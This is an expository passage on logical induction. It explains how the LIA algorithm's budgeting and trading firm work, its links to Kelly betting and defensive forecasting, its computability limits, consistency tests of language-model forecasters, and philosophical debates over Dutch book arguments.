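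Budgeter removes the unlimited losses. It takes a trader and a budget of b dollars and looks at the trader's record in every plausible world. If the trader's net worth has ever fallen to −b or below in a world that was plausible at the time, Budgeter cancels all its later trades. Otherwise it multiplies today's order by the smallest value, over all worlds plausible today, of

1 / max(1, L / (b + V)),

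where V is the trader's net worth in that world before today, and L is what today's order would lose there. The sum b + V is the money the trader has left. If the order cannot lose more than that in any plausible world, the factor is 1 and the order goes through unchanged. If a trader with a $5 budget is down $3 in some world and today's order would lose another $4 there, Budgeter halves the order.

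The trimmed order is still a permitted formula in today's prices, so MarketMaker can treat it like any other.

If the optimist and the pessimist each have a budget of $1, the pessimist has lost 96 cents after eight days. On the ninth day Budgeter lets it risk only the remaining 4 cents, and the price at which the orders cancel rises to 80 cents. The claim comes true again, so the pessimist has lost its whole dollar and places no orders from the tenth day on. The price is then 90 cents, at which the optimist, having made 50 cents in total, orders nothing. If the claims keep coming true, 90 cents is still too low, but the full algorithm includes other traders who will buy at that price.

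A budget can also be too small for a trader with a good strategy. The earlier trader buys one share of "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and the deductive process lists the sentence on day 10. With a budget of $1, the trader has to stop after two shares, and its profit is never more than $1. With a budget of $5, it is never constrained, because its net worth never falls below −$4.50. Nobody can say in advance how long a proof will take, so no single budget suits every trader. But a trader who exploits the market has limited losses, and a budget larger than those losses doesn't change its trades. So a copy of that trader with a large enough budget also exploits the market.

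### One firm for every efficient trader

TradingFirm therefore uses every efficient trader with every whole-dollar budget. This requires a list of the efficient traders, but no program can decide in general whether another program runs in polynomial time. The standard solution is to list all pairs of a program and a polynomial. On day n, TradingFirm runs each program on input n for as many steps as its paired polynomial allows. If the program produces a valid strategy in that time, TradingFirm uses it, and otherwise that trader does nothing that day. The resulting list contains all the efficient traders and no others.

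On day n the firm uses the first n traders on the list. The copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars has weight 2^(−k−b), so the firm's strategy for the day is

Σ 2^(−k−b) × (trader k's order, trimmed to budget b),

summed over k from 1 to n and over b = 1, 2, 3 and so on. There are infinitely many budgets, but beyond a certain size they make no difference, since a program can calculate a sum that trader k could not have lost by day n. All copies with larger budgets place the same order, and the program adds their weights in one step.

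LIA puts the pieces together:

LIA_n = MarketMaker_n(TradingFirm_n(LIA_1, …, LIA_{n−1}), LIA_1, …, LIA_{n−1}).

That is, today's prices are the ones MarketMaker finds for the firm's strategy, given all earlier prices.

The proof that no efficient trader exploits LIA is by contradiction. Suppose trader k did. Then its copy with some budget b would also exploit the market, and joining the firm on day k instead of day 1 would change its total by only a fixed amount. Every other copy can lose at most its own budget times its weight, and these possible losses add up to $2. So in every plausible world, on every day,

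firm's net worth ≥ 2^(−k−b) × (the copy's net worth) − 2.

MarketMaker keeps the firm's total gain below $1. If the copy's net worth had no ceiling, neither would the firm's, so the copy's net worth must have a ceiling.

The two bounds together show that the copy always gains less than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For the tenth trader with a budget of $5, that limit is $98,304, and it doubles with each later place on the list. The criterion requires only that some ceiling exist, so this limit is enough for the proof, but it guarantees little about prices on any particular day. The order of the list and the order in which MarketMaker tries rational prices can both be chosen freely, so the construction yields many different logical inductors.

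### Wealth as weight

MarketMaker doesn't use the deductive process, so new theorems affect prices only through Budgeter. Once the deductive process lists φ, traders who own φ no longer risk losing money on it, so Budgeter lets them place larger orders. Traders who sold φ now lose money on those sales in every plausible world, and some may have to stop trading. Demand for φ therefore rises relative to supply, which raises its price.

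LIA does not need to understand the sentences for this to work. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a theorem prover might supply only statements such as "sentence 92305 or sentence 19666 is true". LIA still develops accurate beliefs about arithmetic if the sentences come from Peano arithmetic, and about set theory if they come from set theory.

A trader's weight in the firm is fixed, but the size of the orders it can place changes. Because it can risk b + V dollars, it can move the price more after it has made money and less after it has lost money. Bayesian learning similarly gives more weight to hypotheses that predicted well.

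*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) shows that the correspondence is exact in a simpler market. Every participant follows the Kelly rule, staking the fraction of their wealth that maximises its expected logarithm. A participant who believes an event has probability q, higher than its price p, stakes (q − p)/(1 − p) of their wealth on it. The price that balances the bets is the average of the participants' beliefs, weighted by wealth.

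Suppose the optimist has two thirds of the money and a belief of 0.9, and the pessimist has one third and a belief of 0.3. The price is again 70 cents, because their shares are in the same ratio as the earlier weights of 1/2 and 1/4. If the event occurs, each bettor's wealth is multiplied by their belief and divided by the price. The optimist's share rises to 6/7, and if both keep their beliefs, the price for the next event of this kind is about 81 cents. A Bayesian who began with a probability of 2/3 that the chance was 0.9, and 1/3 that it was 0.3, would reach the same numbers.

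So the market learns even though neither bettor changes their beliefs. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 bettors with random fixed beliefs and equal starting wealth. After an event happened in 10 of 15 trials, the richest bettors were those who believed its probability was about 2/3, and the distribution of wealth closely matched the Bayesian posterior.

They also prove a guarantee that holds even when no bettor is right. They score forecasts by log loss, a penalty of ln(1/p) for giving probability p to what happened. Over any sequence of events, even one that an adversary chooses, the market's total loss is at most any given bettor's loss plus ln(1/w), where w is the bettor's initial share of the wealth. With 100 bettors who start with equal wealth, the market's loss exceeds the best bettor's by at most about 4.6, however many events there are. The bound holds because, if the market's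 loss is L and the bettor's is L_i, the bettor ends up with a share w × e^(L − L_i) of the money, which can't exceed 1. The argument for TradingFirm similarly bounds any participant's gain by a fixed total divided by the participant's initial weight.

Garrabrant and colleagues describe their work as an extension of this idea to every sentence of a formal language. Unlike Kelly bettors, who each have a probability for the event, LIA's traders need not have any opinion about whether a sentence is true. The trader who buys φ and sells its double negation, or the reverse, profits from the gap between their prices. Ordinary methods of combining experts average the experts' forecasts, while in LIA each trader can contribute one small correction to the combined forecast.

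New traders join every day, so LIA can also start using patterns it had not considered and fit them to what it has already seen. Garrabrant and colleagues regard this as a weak solution to the problem of old evidence, the puzzle of how the already known orbit of Mercury could support Einstein's new theory. It is weak because LIA finds its theories by going through all efficient programs, which explains little about how a scientist comes up with one.

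### Defensive forecasting

The idea of choosing a forecast by examining the bets against it is older than logical induction. In *Defensive Forecasting*, Vovk, Takemura and Shafer describe a game with three players. In each round, Skeptic announces a continuous function S, where S(p) is the number of shares Skeptic will buy if the forecast is p. Forecaster then announces p, and Reality announces the outcome y, which is 1 or 0. Skeptic's capital changes by S(p) × (y − p).

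Forecaster can keep Skeptic's capital from ever growing. If S is zero at some p, Forecaster announces that p. Otherwise, because S is continuous, it is always positive or always negative, and Forecaster announces 1 or 0 respectively. This is MarketMaker's task for a single sentence, but it does not require Brouwer's theorem. It does not require a brute-force search either, because a program can locate the zero by repeatedly halving the interval from 0 to 1.

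Vovk and colleagues use this result to turn laws of probability into forecasting methods. Many of these laws have a corresponding betting strategy that makes Skeptic rich if the forecasts violate the law. If Skeptic uses such a strategy and Forecaster plays as described, the forecasts will obey the law whatever Reality does. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* explains that the method is called "defensive" because Forecaster defends itself against Skeptic. The paper also extends the method to forecasts with more than two outcomes, which requires a fixed-point theorem. *Predictions as statements and decisions* credits Takemura with the first version of the game-theoretic result, in 2004, and treats it as the counterpart of Levin's earlier lemma about tests of randomness.

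The quality of the forecasts depends on Skeptic's test. If Skeptic checks only that the errors average out to zero, Forecaster can pass with useless forecasts, announcing 1 whenever the total of past outcomes exceeds the total of past forecasts, and 0 when it falls short. A better Skeptic also checks the outcomes separately for forecasts near 10%, near 20% and so on. This forces the forecasts to be calibrated, meaning that events with a forecast near 30% happen about 30% of the time.

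One defensive forecasting method gave nearly the same forecasts as Laplace's rule on 1,000 random bits. When Vovk and colleagues added 1,000 zeros and then 1,000 ones, its forecasts fell fairly quickly, then rose again after pausing around 0.5. LIA can be seen as defensive forecasting against a Skeptic who combines all efficient traders, where budgets keep one trader's losses from hiding another's gains.

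Continuity matters here for the same reason as in LIA. Dawid had described a sequence in which the outcome is 1 exactly when the forecast is below 0.5. Forecasts on this sequence are always wrong in a predictable direction, so they can't be calibrated under a test that separates forecasts just below 0.5 from those just above. Defensive forecasts approach 0.5 on this sequence, and they pass a continuous test because it can't separate forecasts that sharply.

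If Skeptic's bets may be discontinuous, Forecaster can still succeed by choosing its forecasts at random. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk, 2007) derives this version from the continuous one by smoothing Skeptic's bets until they are continuous. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest a similar variation on logical induction, in which traders see only true-or-false answers instead of prices. Each answer is drawn at random, with the price as the probability of "true".

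### What the algorithm leaves out

LIA takes only the deductive process as input and outputs only prices. None of its three subroutines contains a utility function. MarketMaker accepts the first list of prices that passes its test, without ranking the lists that would pass. The dollars in the test only measure how much a pattern of trades can gain at those prices, and LIA doesn't try to earn them.

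LIA also has no actions. The deductive process reveals the same sentences whatever the prices are, so LIA cannot use a price to bring anything about, although a price can determine whether a sentence about that price, such as χ, is true. The traders place orders, which may or may not make them agents with goals, but LIA as a whole has no options to choose between.

LIA also doesn't choose which sentences to price. On day n, it prices the sentences that appear in the orders of the first n traders, and the list of traders is fixed from the start. Someone who wanted LIA's probability for Goldbach's conjecture couldn't direct it to concentrate on sentences that might imply or refute the conjecture. Garrabrant and colleagues count such direction as a separate requirement on good reasoning, which they trace to Savage, and say that LIA does not meet it.

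## What the criterion says about a reasoner with a finite budget

Most guarantees for logical inductors describe what happens as the number of days goes to infinity. For example, suppose an efficient program writes out a list of theorems φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, …, perhaps with very long proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's price for φ_n on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if the deductive process doesn't list φ_n until long after day n. But the price of φ_1000 on day 1,000 could be 99 cents or 2 cents without contradicting the theorem. A reasoner with a finite budget can only compute prices up to some particular day, and the criterion guarantees very little about those prices.

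### What a finite record can show

The inductor in the earlier example, which prices everything at zero on day 23, is still a logical inductor. If some trader exploited the altered market, a second trader could exploit the original one, which the criterion rules out. The second trader places no orders up to day 23 and stores a table of that day's altered prices, which is finite if the market prices finitely many sentences a day, as LIA does. From day 24 on, it places the same orders as the first trader, using the table wherever the first trader's strategy refers to day 23. The two traders' net worths differ only by what the first made or lost in 23 days, which is a fixed amount, so the second trader's losses are also bounded and its gains are unbounded. The same argument works for any finite number of altered days.

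No finite record of prices can show whether a reasoner meets the criterion. A reasoner could set any prices for the first million days, even 90 cents for both "1 + 1 = 2" and its negation, and still be a logical inductor if it used LIA's prices from then on, because its prices would differ from LIA's on only finitely many days. A reasoner that used LIA's prices for the first million days and then priced every sentence at zero would fail the criterion, because a trader could exploit it by buying a share of "1 + 1 = 2" every day.

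Reading a reasoner's program can sometimes settle whether it meets the criterion, as in the proof for LIA, but no method works for every program. Consider a market that runs some program M for n steps on day n. It copies LIA's prices while M is still running and prices everything at zero once M has stopped. This market is a logical inductor if and only if M never stops. A method that could always tell whether a market is a logical inductor could therefore tell whether any program ever stops. This is the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case.

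A reasoner can fail to be epistemically efficient, in Yudkowsky's sense, on a single day, but it can't fail the logical induction criterion that way. If a child who knows that 1 + 1 = 2 can see that today's price is too low, that price is inefficient relative to the child. A logical inductor can be inefficient relative to almost anyone for any finite stretch of time.

### Running time and rates

LIA is computable, but this means only that each day's prices can be found in a finite time. Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors are not intended for practical use and should be compared with Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which no program can run. They give no running time for LIA because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and tries prices.

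Suppose the traders' orders on some day mention 100 sentences, and MarketMaker, the subroutine that sets prices, searches prices in steps of a tenth of a cent. There are about 10^300 possible lists of prices. To test one list, MarketMaker may have to check the value of the orders under 2^100, or about 10^30, combinations of true and false. The search may stop early, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it will.

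An algorithm that converges in fewer days is not necessarily better, because a "day" is not a fixed amount of computing time. A market that published only LIA's prices for days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on would get close to its limiting prices in fewer days, but each day's prices would take much longer to compute. Garrabrant and colleagues expect some trade-off of this kind for all logical inductors and leave its exact form as an open problem.

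LIA's kth trader, with a budget of b dollars, can gain less than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars in total. Suppose the tenth trader buys one share of "1 + 1 = 2" every day, and the deductive process has listed the sentence by day 10, when this trader joins. The trader then risks nothing, so a budget of $1 is enough, and its total gain stays below $6,144. If the price is 50 cents, it gains 50 cents a day, so its cap allows the price to stay there for about 12,000 days, or more than 33 years if each market day were a calendar day. If the trader were fiftieth on the list and joined on day 50, the figure would be about 13 quadrillion days. Other traders may correct the price much sooner, but the criterion does not require it. The cap also limits only the number of days with a bad price, and some of them could come very late.

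One might hope for a program that at least says how long to wait. Given a sentence φ and a margin, such as 10 cents, it would name a day after which the price of φ stays above 90 cents if φ is a theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no such program exists for any logical inductor over a theory like Peano arithmetic. If it did, you could find out whether any sentence φ is a theorem by running two searches side by side:

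- One search looks for a proof of φ.
- The other tries smaller and smaller margins, and looks for a day, later than the one the program named, on which the price of φ is too low.

If φ is a theorem, you will eventually find a proof, and the price of φ will stay within the margin of $1 after the day the program names. If φ is not a theorem, its price converges to a limit below $1, by an argument that mirrors the one showing that the price of an unrefuted sentence does not converge to zero. For a small enough margin, the price must then be outside the margin on some later day, and you will find that day. Either way you get a correct answer in finite time. But no program can decide for every sentence whether it is a theorem of Peano arithmetic, so the program that names the day cannot exist either.

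You therefore can't tell from a price how far it still has to move. A theorem priced at 60 cents today may reach 99 cents tomorrow or after a billion days, and there is no general way to calculate which.

### Cheaper inductors

A tighter time limit on traders gives an inductor that takes less computation to run but is weaker. Garrabrant and colleagues note that their method also works with linear-time traders, whose programs take a number of steps proportional to n on day n. If finding a mispriced claim on day n takes about n³ steps, no linear-time trader can find it in time to bet on it, and the market can go on mispricing such claims forever.

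Which guarantees still hold depends on how long the traders in their proofs take to run. The traders used to prove that the limiting prices are coherent need only about log n steps to write out the order for day n, so they also belong to the linear-time class. The trader used to prove that the price of an unrefuted sentence stays above zero takes about n³ log n steps as the 2016 paper describes it. A faster trader might work, but the published proof, as written, does not apply to a linear-time market.

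Admitting fewer traders does not by itself make the search for prices practical. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest also picking a limited domain and a collection of constant-time and linear-time traders, then using standard approximation methods such as gradient descent (repeated small adjustments that reduce an error) to find roughly stable prices. They leave it as an empirical question whether such a system would learn to respect logical patterns. They are hopeful because Solomonoff's predictor is uncomputable, yet its basic idea of combining many experts and giving more weight to the accurate ones is common in practical machine learning.

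### What no computable reasoner can have

More computing time would remove some of these limits but not others. Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen features that writers on logical uncertainty have wanted in a good reasoner. They designed LIA to have only two, computability and resistance to efficient bookies, and prove that ten more follow. LIA lacks three others: efficiency, the ability to be directed to think about a particular question, and Gaifman inductivity, which no computable reasoner can combine with coherent limiting beliefs.

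The Gaifman property, named after the logician Haim Gaifman, concerns claims of the form "for every x, ψ(x)". As a reasoner sees more instances and all of them are true, its probability for the general claim should approach 1. For example, a reasoner that checks that 4, 6, 8 and so on are each the sum of two primes should become ever more confident in Goldbach's conjecture, and would be certain after seeing every case.

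A logical inductor over Peano arithmetic does not satisfy this. One counterexample is the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent, meaning that no number encodes a proof of a contradiction. Assuming that the theory proves only truths, each instance of this statement is a theorem, so the inductor's price for each instance approaches $1. But by Gödel's theorem the general statement is neither provable nor refutable, so its limiting price must be strictly between $0 and $1. That price can be high, but the criterion doesn't determine how high.

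Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that this is not unique to logical induction. In Garrabrant and colleagues' account of the result, no computable procedure can converge to beliefs that are Gaifman inductive, coherent in even a very weak sense, and non-dogmatic, meaning that they give extreme probabilities only to what is provable or refutable. The title of Sawin and Demski's paper describes the drawback of requiring Gaifman's property, which is that computable probabilities that converge on believing true sentences of the form "for every x" will disbelieve true sentences of the form "for every x there is a y".

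*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) gives an argument that shows where the difficulty comes from. It uses a stronger condition, also due to Gaifman, which requires the probability of "some x has property ψ" to be the limit, as n grows, of the probabilities of "one of the first n numbers has property ψ". Suppose probabilities meet this condition, give every theorem probability 1 and add up correctly.

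The argument starts with claims that some number has a property that a calculation can check. If such a claim is true, Peano arithmetic proves it, so its probability is 1. If it is false, the theory refutes every finite version, which says that one of the first n numbers has the property. Those versions all have probability 0, so the claim's probability, which is their limit, is also 0. The negations of these claims, which say that every number lacks the property, therefore also get the right values. The same reasoning applies to claims with one more "for some" or "for every" in front, and so on through all the sentences of arithmetic, so every true sentence gets probability 1 and every false one gets 0.

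Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can single out the true sentences of arithmetic. A formula of arithmetic can always define the limit of a computable sequence of prices, so no such limit can single out the true sentences.

Mercier and colleagues then drop Gaifman's condition. They were following the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who wanted a system of probabilities that a machine could use and that covered a language rich enough for science. They still require that every theorem of Peano arithmetic has probability 1, and that probabilities add when the theory proves that two sentences cannot both be true. They prove that no program can compute probabilities that meet even these two requirements.

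The proof turns the probabilities into a list of answers to every question in arithmetic. The procedure goes through all the sentences in a fixed order and accepts either each sentence or its negation, keeping the joint probability of everything accepted so far above zero. At least one of the two choices always works, because their joint probabilities add up to the previous one. If a program could compute the probabilities, it could also carry out this procedure, since it can confirm that a number is above zero by calculating it precisely enough. The accepted sentences would be consistent with Peano arithmetic and settle every question in its language. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no program can produce such a list.

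LIA is a program, yet its limiting prices meet both requirements. This is possible because a sequence of computable prices can have a limit that no program can compute. For example, a program can price the claim "program M stops" at $0 on day n if M is still running after n steps, and at $1 otherwise. The price of each claim changes at most once, but a program that could compute all the limits would solve the halting problem.

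Mercier and colleagues call probabilities of this kind limit computable, and prove that some limit-computable probabilities meet their two requirements. They do not discuss logical induction, but LIA's limiting prices are another example. The impossibility result does not apply to the prices on any particular day, because those prices are not coherent. The result also rules out probabilities that a program can approach only from below, or only from above. So LIA's prices cannot all rise steadily towards their limits, because each price would then be a lower bound on its limit.

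Mercier and colleagues think limit-computable probabilities are useless to finite beings, for whom "a miss here is as good as a mile". They accept that scientists often rely on results about infinitely large samples, but point out that those results usually come with a rate of convergence. Without one, you cannot tell at any stage how close the current estimate is to the limit, or even whether it is too high or too low.

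This objection to treating the limiting prices as a reasoner's beliefs is fair, but it has less force against logical induction as a whole, because many of its theorems concern the price of the nth sentence on day n, before the deductive process has settled it. LIA's daily prices come close to what Mercier and colleagues say is still missing, a computable probability function that "learns *logically*". But the theorems about daily prices also guarantee only that errors eventually shrink to zero, so the demand for a rate applies to them too.

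### Is the criterion too strong to approximate?

Uncomputable or slow ideals can still be useful if methods that need less computation can approximate them. For example, a computer can evaluate a smooth function at finitely many points and bound the error in between. The logical induction criterion doesn't seem to allow this, because it admits no small failures. Suppose a version of LIA saved time by ignoring every trader with a weight below one in a trillion. An ignored trader whose gains would grow without limit, however slowly, could then exploit the market. Its gains would still be unlimited after being multiplied by its tiny weight, so LIA has to include every efficient trader eventually.

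The criterion also requires knowledge that an intelligent reasoner might reasonably lack. For example, the binary digits of pi look random, and nobody knows a way to guess the next one from those before it, so ½ seems the right probability for the claim "the nth binary digit of pi is 1" until the reasoner does the calculation. But a program can calculate the nth digit in polynomial time and bet on it on day n. A logical inductor's price for the nth claim on day n must therefore approach the correct value, $0 or $1, as n grows, which depends more on computing power than on recognising a pattern.

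How serious this is depends on what a day stands for. The market has unlimited time to set its prices on day n, so it can calculate the digit. For unpredictable digits too distant for any efficient program to compute, the inductor settles on ½. The demand therefore fits the theory's idea of a limited reasoner, but that reasoner is much more powerful than any that has to answer quickly.

A weaker criterion might cover only traders that are simple by a measure such as Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. LIA could then list its traders in order of simplicity. This would reduce the number of traders, but it would not solve the problem with pi, because a short program can calculate the digits of pi and bet on them. A tight enough limit on running time would exclude this trader, so the linear-time version is a more natural remedy. Neither proposal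 measures how badly a market fails.

### Measuring exploitability in real forecasters

One can measure how exploitable a set of forecasts is by how much a bookie could make from it. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to language models that predict future events. Forecasters are usually graded after the events happen, which may take years, but their answers to logically related questions can be checked for consistency immediately.

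Their example is a model that gives both the Democratic and the Republican party a 60% chance of winning the 2024 US presidential election. A trader who sold one share in each party at those prices, with each share paying $1 if that party wins, would receive $1.20 and pay out at most $1, for a guaranteed profit of at least 20 cents. The Dutch book against credences of 0.51 and 0.51 made only 2 cents, so the size of the arbitrage shows how inconsistent the forecasts are.

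Paleka and colleagues automated the whole test. Their system generates basic questions, builds logically related questions from them, collects the forecaster's probabilities and measures the inconsistency. To find out whether consistency is related to accuracy, they also built an ordinary forecasting benchmark and calculated Brier scores, which average the squared difference between each forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). They report that the consistency measures, which can be calculated before the outcomes are known, correlate with the Brier scores. They also released consistency questions about events that will be settled by 2028, so that anyone can recheck the correlation over a longer period.

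This test is close to the classical Dutch book, so a reasoner can pass it and fail the logical induction criterion, or the reverse. The reasoner who priced every toss of the always-heads coin at 50 cents would pass any consistency check, while LIA would fail one on any given day.

The correlation with accuracy is therefore an empirical finding about the forecasters that Paleka and colleagues tested. Coherence alone does not explain it, so training a model to be consistent won't necessarily make it more accurate. A plausible explanation for the correlation is that forecasters that keep track of how questions relate also tend to have more information about the world.

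*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) later tested coherence without using arbitrage. It examined a language model's confidence in its answers to factual questions, some of which had two steps, with the answer to the first needed for the second. A model that can answer the whole question must also be able to answer the second step when told the answer to the first, so it should never be more confident about the whole question than about the second step given that answer. The main model, Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, broke this rule on 31.0% of questions when the researchers measured confidence by sampling 16 answers and counting how many agreed.

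They also tried two other measures, asking the model to state a probability and reading off the probability it assigned to the word "True" when checking its answer. These broke the rule only 4.9% of the time, but that was because nearly all the scores were close to certainty and so could hardly differ. The scores were still inconsistent. The probabilities of different answers to one question should add up to 1, but the total was too high by about 5 on average for the stated probabilities and about 4 for the "True" measure. A bettor who bought $1 shares in all the sampled answers at the stated probabilities would lose roughly $5 a question, because at most one answer can be right.

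The 31% figure needs careful interpretation, because the frequency of an answer in repeated samples may not equal the model's degree of belief in it. Matta and colleagues acknowledge that a violation could come from incoherent beliefs or from a poor way of measuring them, but they argue that in either case the measured numbers can't be treated as coherent probabilities.

They also compared coherence with calibration. Common ways of reducing calibration error left coherence violations unchanged, and training on human feedback or having the model reason step by step made its confidence more useful but not coherent. This is compatible with the correlation found by Paleka and colleagues, who compared the accuracy of different forecasters, because accuracy depends on more than calibration. A model that always states its average success rate is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish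 its right answers from its wrong ones. In a logical inductor, calibration and coherence both follow from one criterion, but only in the long run. A finite predictor can have one without the other, so each needs its own test.

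## Whether the betting argument brings in a goal

The classical Dutch book test and the logical induction criterion both express faults in a reasoner's probabilities as amounts of money. Losing money is bad only for someone who wants money, so the criterion may assume a preference. Garrabrant and colleagues lend this objection some support by describing a price as both a credence and "a stance with respect to which bets are desirable or not", since nothing is desirable to a reasoner without preferences. A related objection is that the traders seem to seek profit, so the theory may only have moved the goals from the reasoner to the traders.

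### Sure losses and inconsistent prices

Philosophers disagree about what a Dutch book shows. On the pragmatic reading, it shows that incoherent beliefs can cost you money. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of this reasoning, you ought to obey the probability axioms because you find bets at your own odds acceptable, and if your credences break the axioms, a bookie can combine such bets into a sure loss.

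The betting argument is weak as advice about money. You may never meet a bookie who would exploit you, and you can always decline to bet. The bookie could also take the opposite side of every bet and give you a sure gain. Hájek points out that this "Czech Book" seems to recommend breaking the axioms. He avoids the problem by assuming that you accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. Coherent people then accept sure gains too, so the chance of one is no reason to be incoherent, but only incoherent people accept bets that together guarantee a loss.

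Some defenders imagine that you must post a price and trade with anyone at that price. Even then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, the best price to post on a logical claim may not be the most reasonable credence. Suppose a bookie who knows the 87,653rd digit of pi will trade one share with you that pays $1 if the digit is a 7. At a price of 10 cents, your expected loss is 18 cents. At a price of zero, you lose only if the digit is a 7, and your expected loss is 10 cents. Self-interest therefore favours posting zero, as if you were certain that the digit is not a 7.

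Frank Ramsey mentioned the cunning bettor only in passing, and Skyrms argues in *Coherence* that the bettor is a "dramatic device" for showing a deeper inconsistency. In his example, a bookie sets a value of one ounce of gold on a contract that pays a pound of gold if the horse Stewball wins, and the same value on a similar contract for Molly. The bookie sets a value of four ounces on a third contract, which pays a pound if either horse wins. Holding the first two contracts together pays exactly what the third pays, so the bookie has valued the same thing at both two ounces and four. This would be inconsistent even if no customer noticed. Skyrms treats the question of which odds a bookie should post as separate. Incoherent odds would make the bookie money if the only customer foolishly took the losing side of every bet.

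This inconsistency arises only if two contracts together are worth the sum of their separate values. *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* credits Henry Kyburg (1978) and Frederic Schick (1986) with the objection that they need not be. Skyrms grants that a bet that pays a sow and a boar may be worth more to you than two separate bets that pay one animal each, and that a hundred pounds of gold may not be worth a hundred times as much to you as one pound. One bet can also change the value of another. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes an agent who has made a large bet that she will buy no more bets that day, and who may therefore refuse bets priced exactly at her credences. An agent who cares about the net result of all her transactions has no obvious reason to accept each bet in a Dutch book just because it is fair on its own.

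Skyrms replies by distinguishing the physical goods from their utility. A quart of water and a quart of alcohol make less than two quarts of liquid, but this does not refute arithmetic. He measures each payoff in utility and defines the combination of two bets as the arrangement whose utility, in every possible situation, is the sum of theirs. Sows and boars are then no counterexample, because the values add by definition. Anyone who still objects has to question utility theory itself. But this defence strengthens the worry about preferences, because a reasoner without a utility function has no scale on which to add the payoffs.

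Christensen (1996), in *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized*, tries to remove preferences from the betting argument. Ramsey and de Finetti defined degrees of belief by preferences among bets, which made incoherent belief a kind of inconsistent preference. Christensen asks us to imagine agents with beliefs about the world but no preferences. If one of them thinks P is more likely than "P or Q", something is wrong with that belief, and it would be strange to say that the problem lies in preferences the agent might have had.

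In Christensen's view, a degree of belief justifies judging certain odds fair, but is not a disposition to bet at them. *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism* (Christensen 2001) restates the betting argument using a "simple agent" who values only money and values every dollar equally. If this agent's beliefs justify odds that guarantee a loss, the beliefs are defective. The agent's desire for money is used only to diagnose the defect, and the same beliefs would be just as defective in someone who wanted other things or nothing.

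Between those two papers, Maher's *Depragmatized Dutch Book Arguments* criticised several attempts of this kind, including Christensen's. According to Christensen, Maher asked why beliefs that justify each of two bets should also justify the two combined. Consider a simple agent who has credence 1/3 in P and 1/3 in "not P". A bookie can buy a $1 bet on each for 67 cents in total and be sure of collecting $1. A critic could say that the odds are bad in combination but neither belief is at fault. Christensen cannot answer that probabilities must add up to 1, because that is what he wants to prove. He relies on a more general intuition that beliefs should fit together, which he accepts a critic may contest.

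### The criterion without money

Garrabrant and colleagues also introduce exploitation by imagining a person behind the market, who has to buy and sell at the listed prices and pay $1 a share when a sentence is proved. They call this analogy "illustrative but incomplete". Their formal definition contains no such person, so there is no one who could refuse the trades or insist on judging them as a package.

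The definition does not need money either. A strategy's cash term is fixed by the day's prices, so a trader's net worth in a world W after n days is

Σ ξ · (W(φ) − P_i(φ)),

where the sum runs over the days i up to n and the sentences φ traded on each, and ξ is the number of shares bought. W(φ) is 1 or 0, and P_i(φ) is the price, so each bracket is simply the error in a probability. In the earlier example, where a trader bought three shares of φ at 40 cents and sold two of ψ at 30 cents, the errors are 0.6 and −0.3 if φ is true and ψ is false. The weighted sum is 3 × 0.6 + (−2) × (−0.3) = 2.4, the same $2.40 as before.

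The criterion can therefore be stated without shares, dollars or bets. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient program can produce weights, varying continuously with the prices, that make the weighted sum of the market's errors bounded below but not above across all days and plausible worlds.

Schick's objection does not apply to this sum. Garrabrant and colleagues define the value of a combination of sentences as the weighted sum of the values of its parts, as Skyrms does for bets, but they add truth values instead of utilities. Adding dollars this way also does not assume a reasoner who, like Christensen's simple agent, values every dollar equally. Suppose each net worth x is replaced with u(x), where u is any increasing function without limits in either direction, such as the cube root. A set of net worths has a floor but no ceiling exactly when the transformed set does, so the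 same traders exploit the market. The shape of the utility function can strongly affect an ordinary gambler's choices, but it would matter here only if u levelled off, as it might for someone who had no use for more than a million dollars.

The criterion is also a poor guide for anyone who does want money. It allows the million-dollar loss on day 23 in the earlier example, but it rules out letting the price of an independent sentence fall towards zero, even though shares in that sentence never pay out. Someone worried about money would care about the loss and ignore the price of the independent sentence.

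Logical induction therefore fits neither the pragmatic reading nor the reading that a Dutch book reveals inconsistent evaluations. A logical inductor can have inconsistent prices today, such as different prices for a sentence and its double negation. A reasoner who prices every toss of the always-heads coin at 50 cents has consistent prices but can still be exploited. Nobody could have found that reasoner's mistake without seeing how the coin landed, whereas Christensen thought that a Dutch book reveals a defect internal to the agent's beliefs because anyone can find it without knowing how the world is. In logical induction, an exploiting trader shows that the reasoner never learned some pattern, which is a fault in predicting rather than valuing.

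The traders also bet across time, which raises another of Christensen's doubts. Bets at prices from different days can guarantee you a loss if you change your mind, but your beliefs on different days need not fit together as your beliefs at one moment should. You may reasonably distrust the beliefs you would have after taking a drug, or after forgetting some trivial fact. A trader who exploits a thousand swings in a price between 40 and 60 cents makes only $200, which the criterion allows. The criterion excludes only a reasoner who keeps changing its mind substantially forever.

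### Whether the traders are agents

A trader is formally just a sequence of strategies, though Garrabrant and colleagues suggest thinking of it as a person who sees what day it is, thinks for a while and produces a strategy. A program that buys one share of "1 + 1 = 2" every day needs no concept of profit, and neither does one that trades φ against its double negation. Suppose another program estimates the expected profit of a thousand strategies each morning and always chooses to buy one share of "1 + 1 = 2". It produces the same sequence as the first program, so the two are the same trader under the definition.

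The logical induction criterion applies to every efficient trader, including the many that lose money, so it doesn't select among them. Only the logical induction algorithm (LIA) does, by giving traders more influence as they gain money. A trader can gain influence this way without representing profit or pursuing it.

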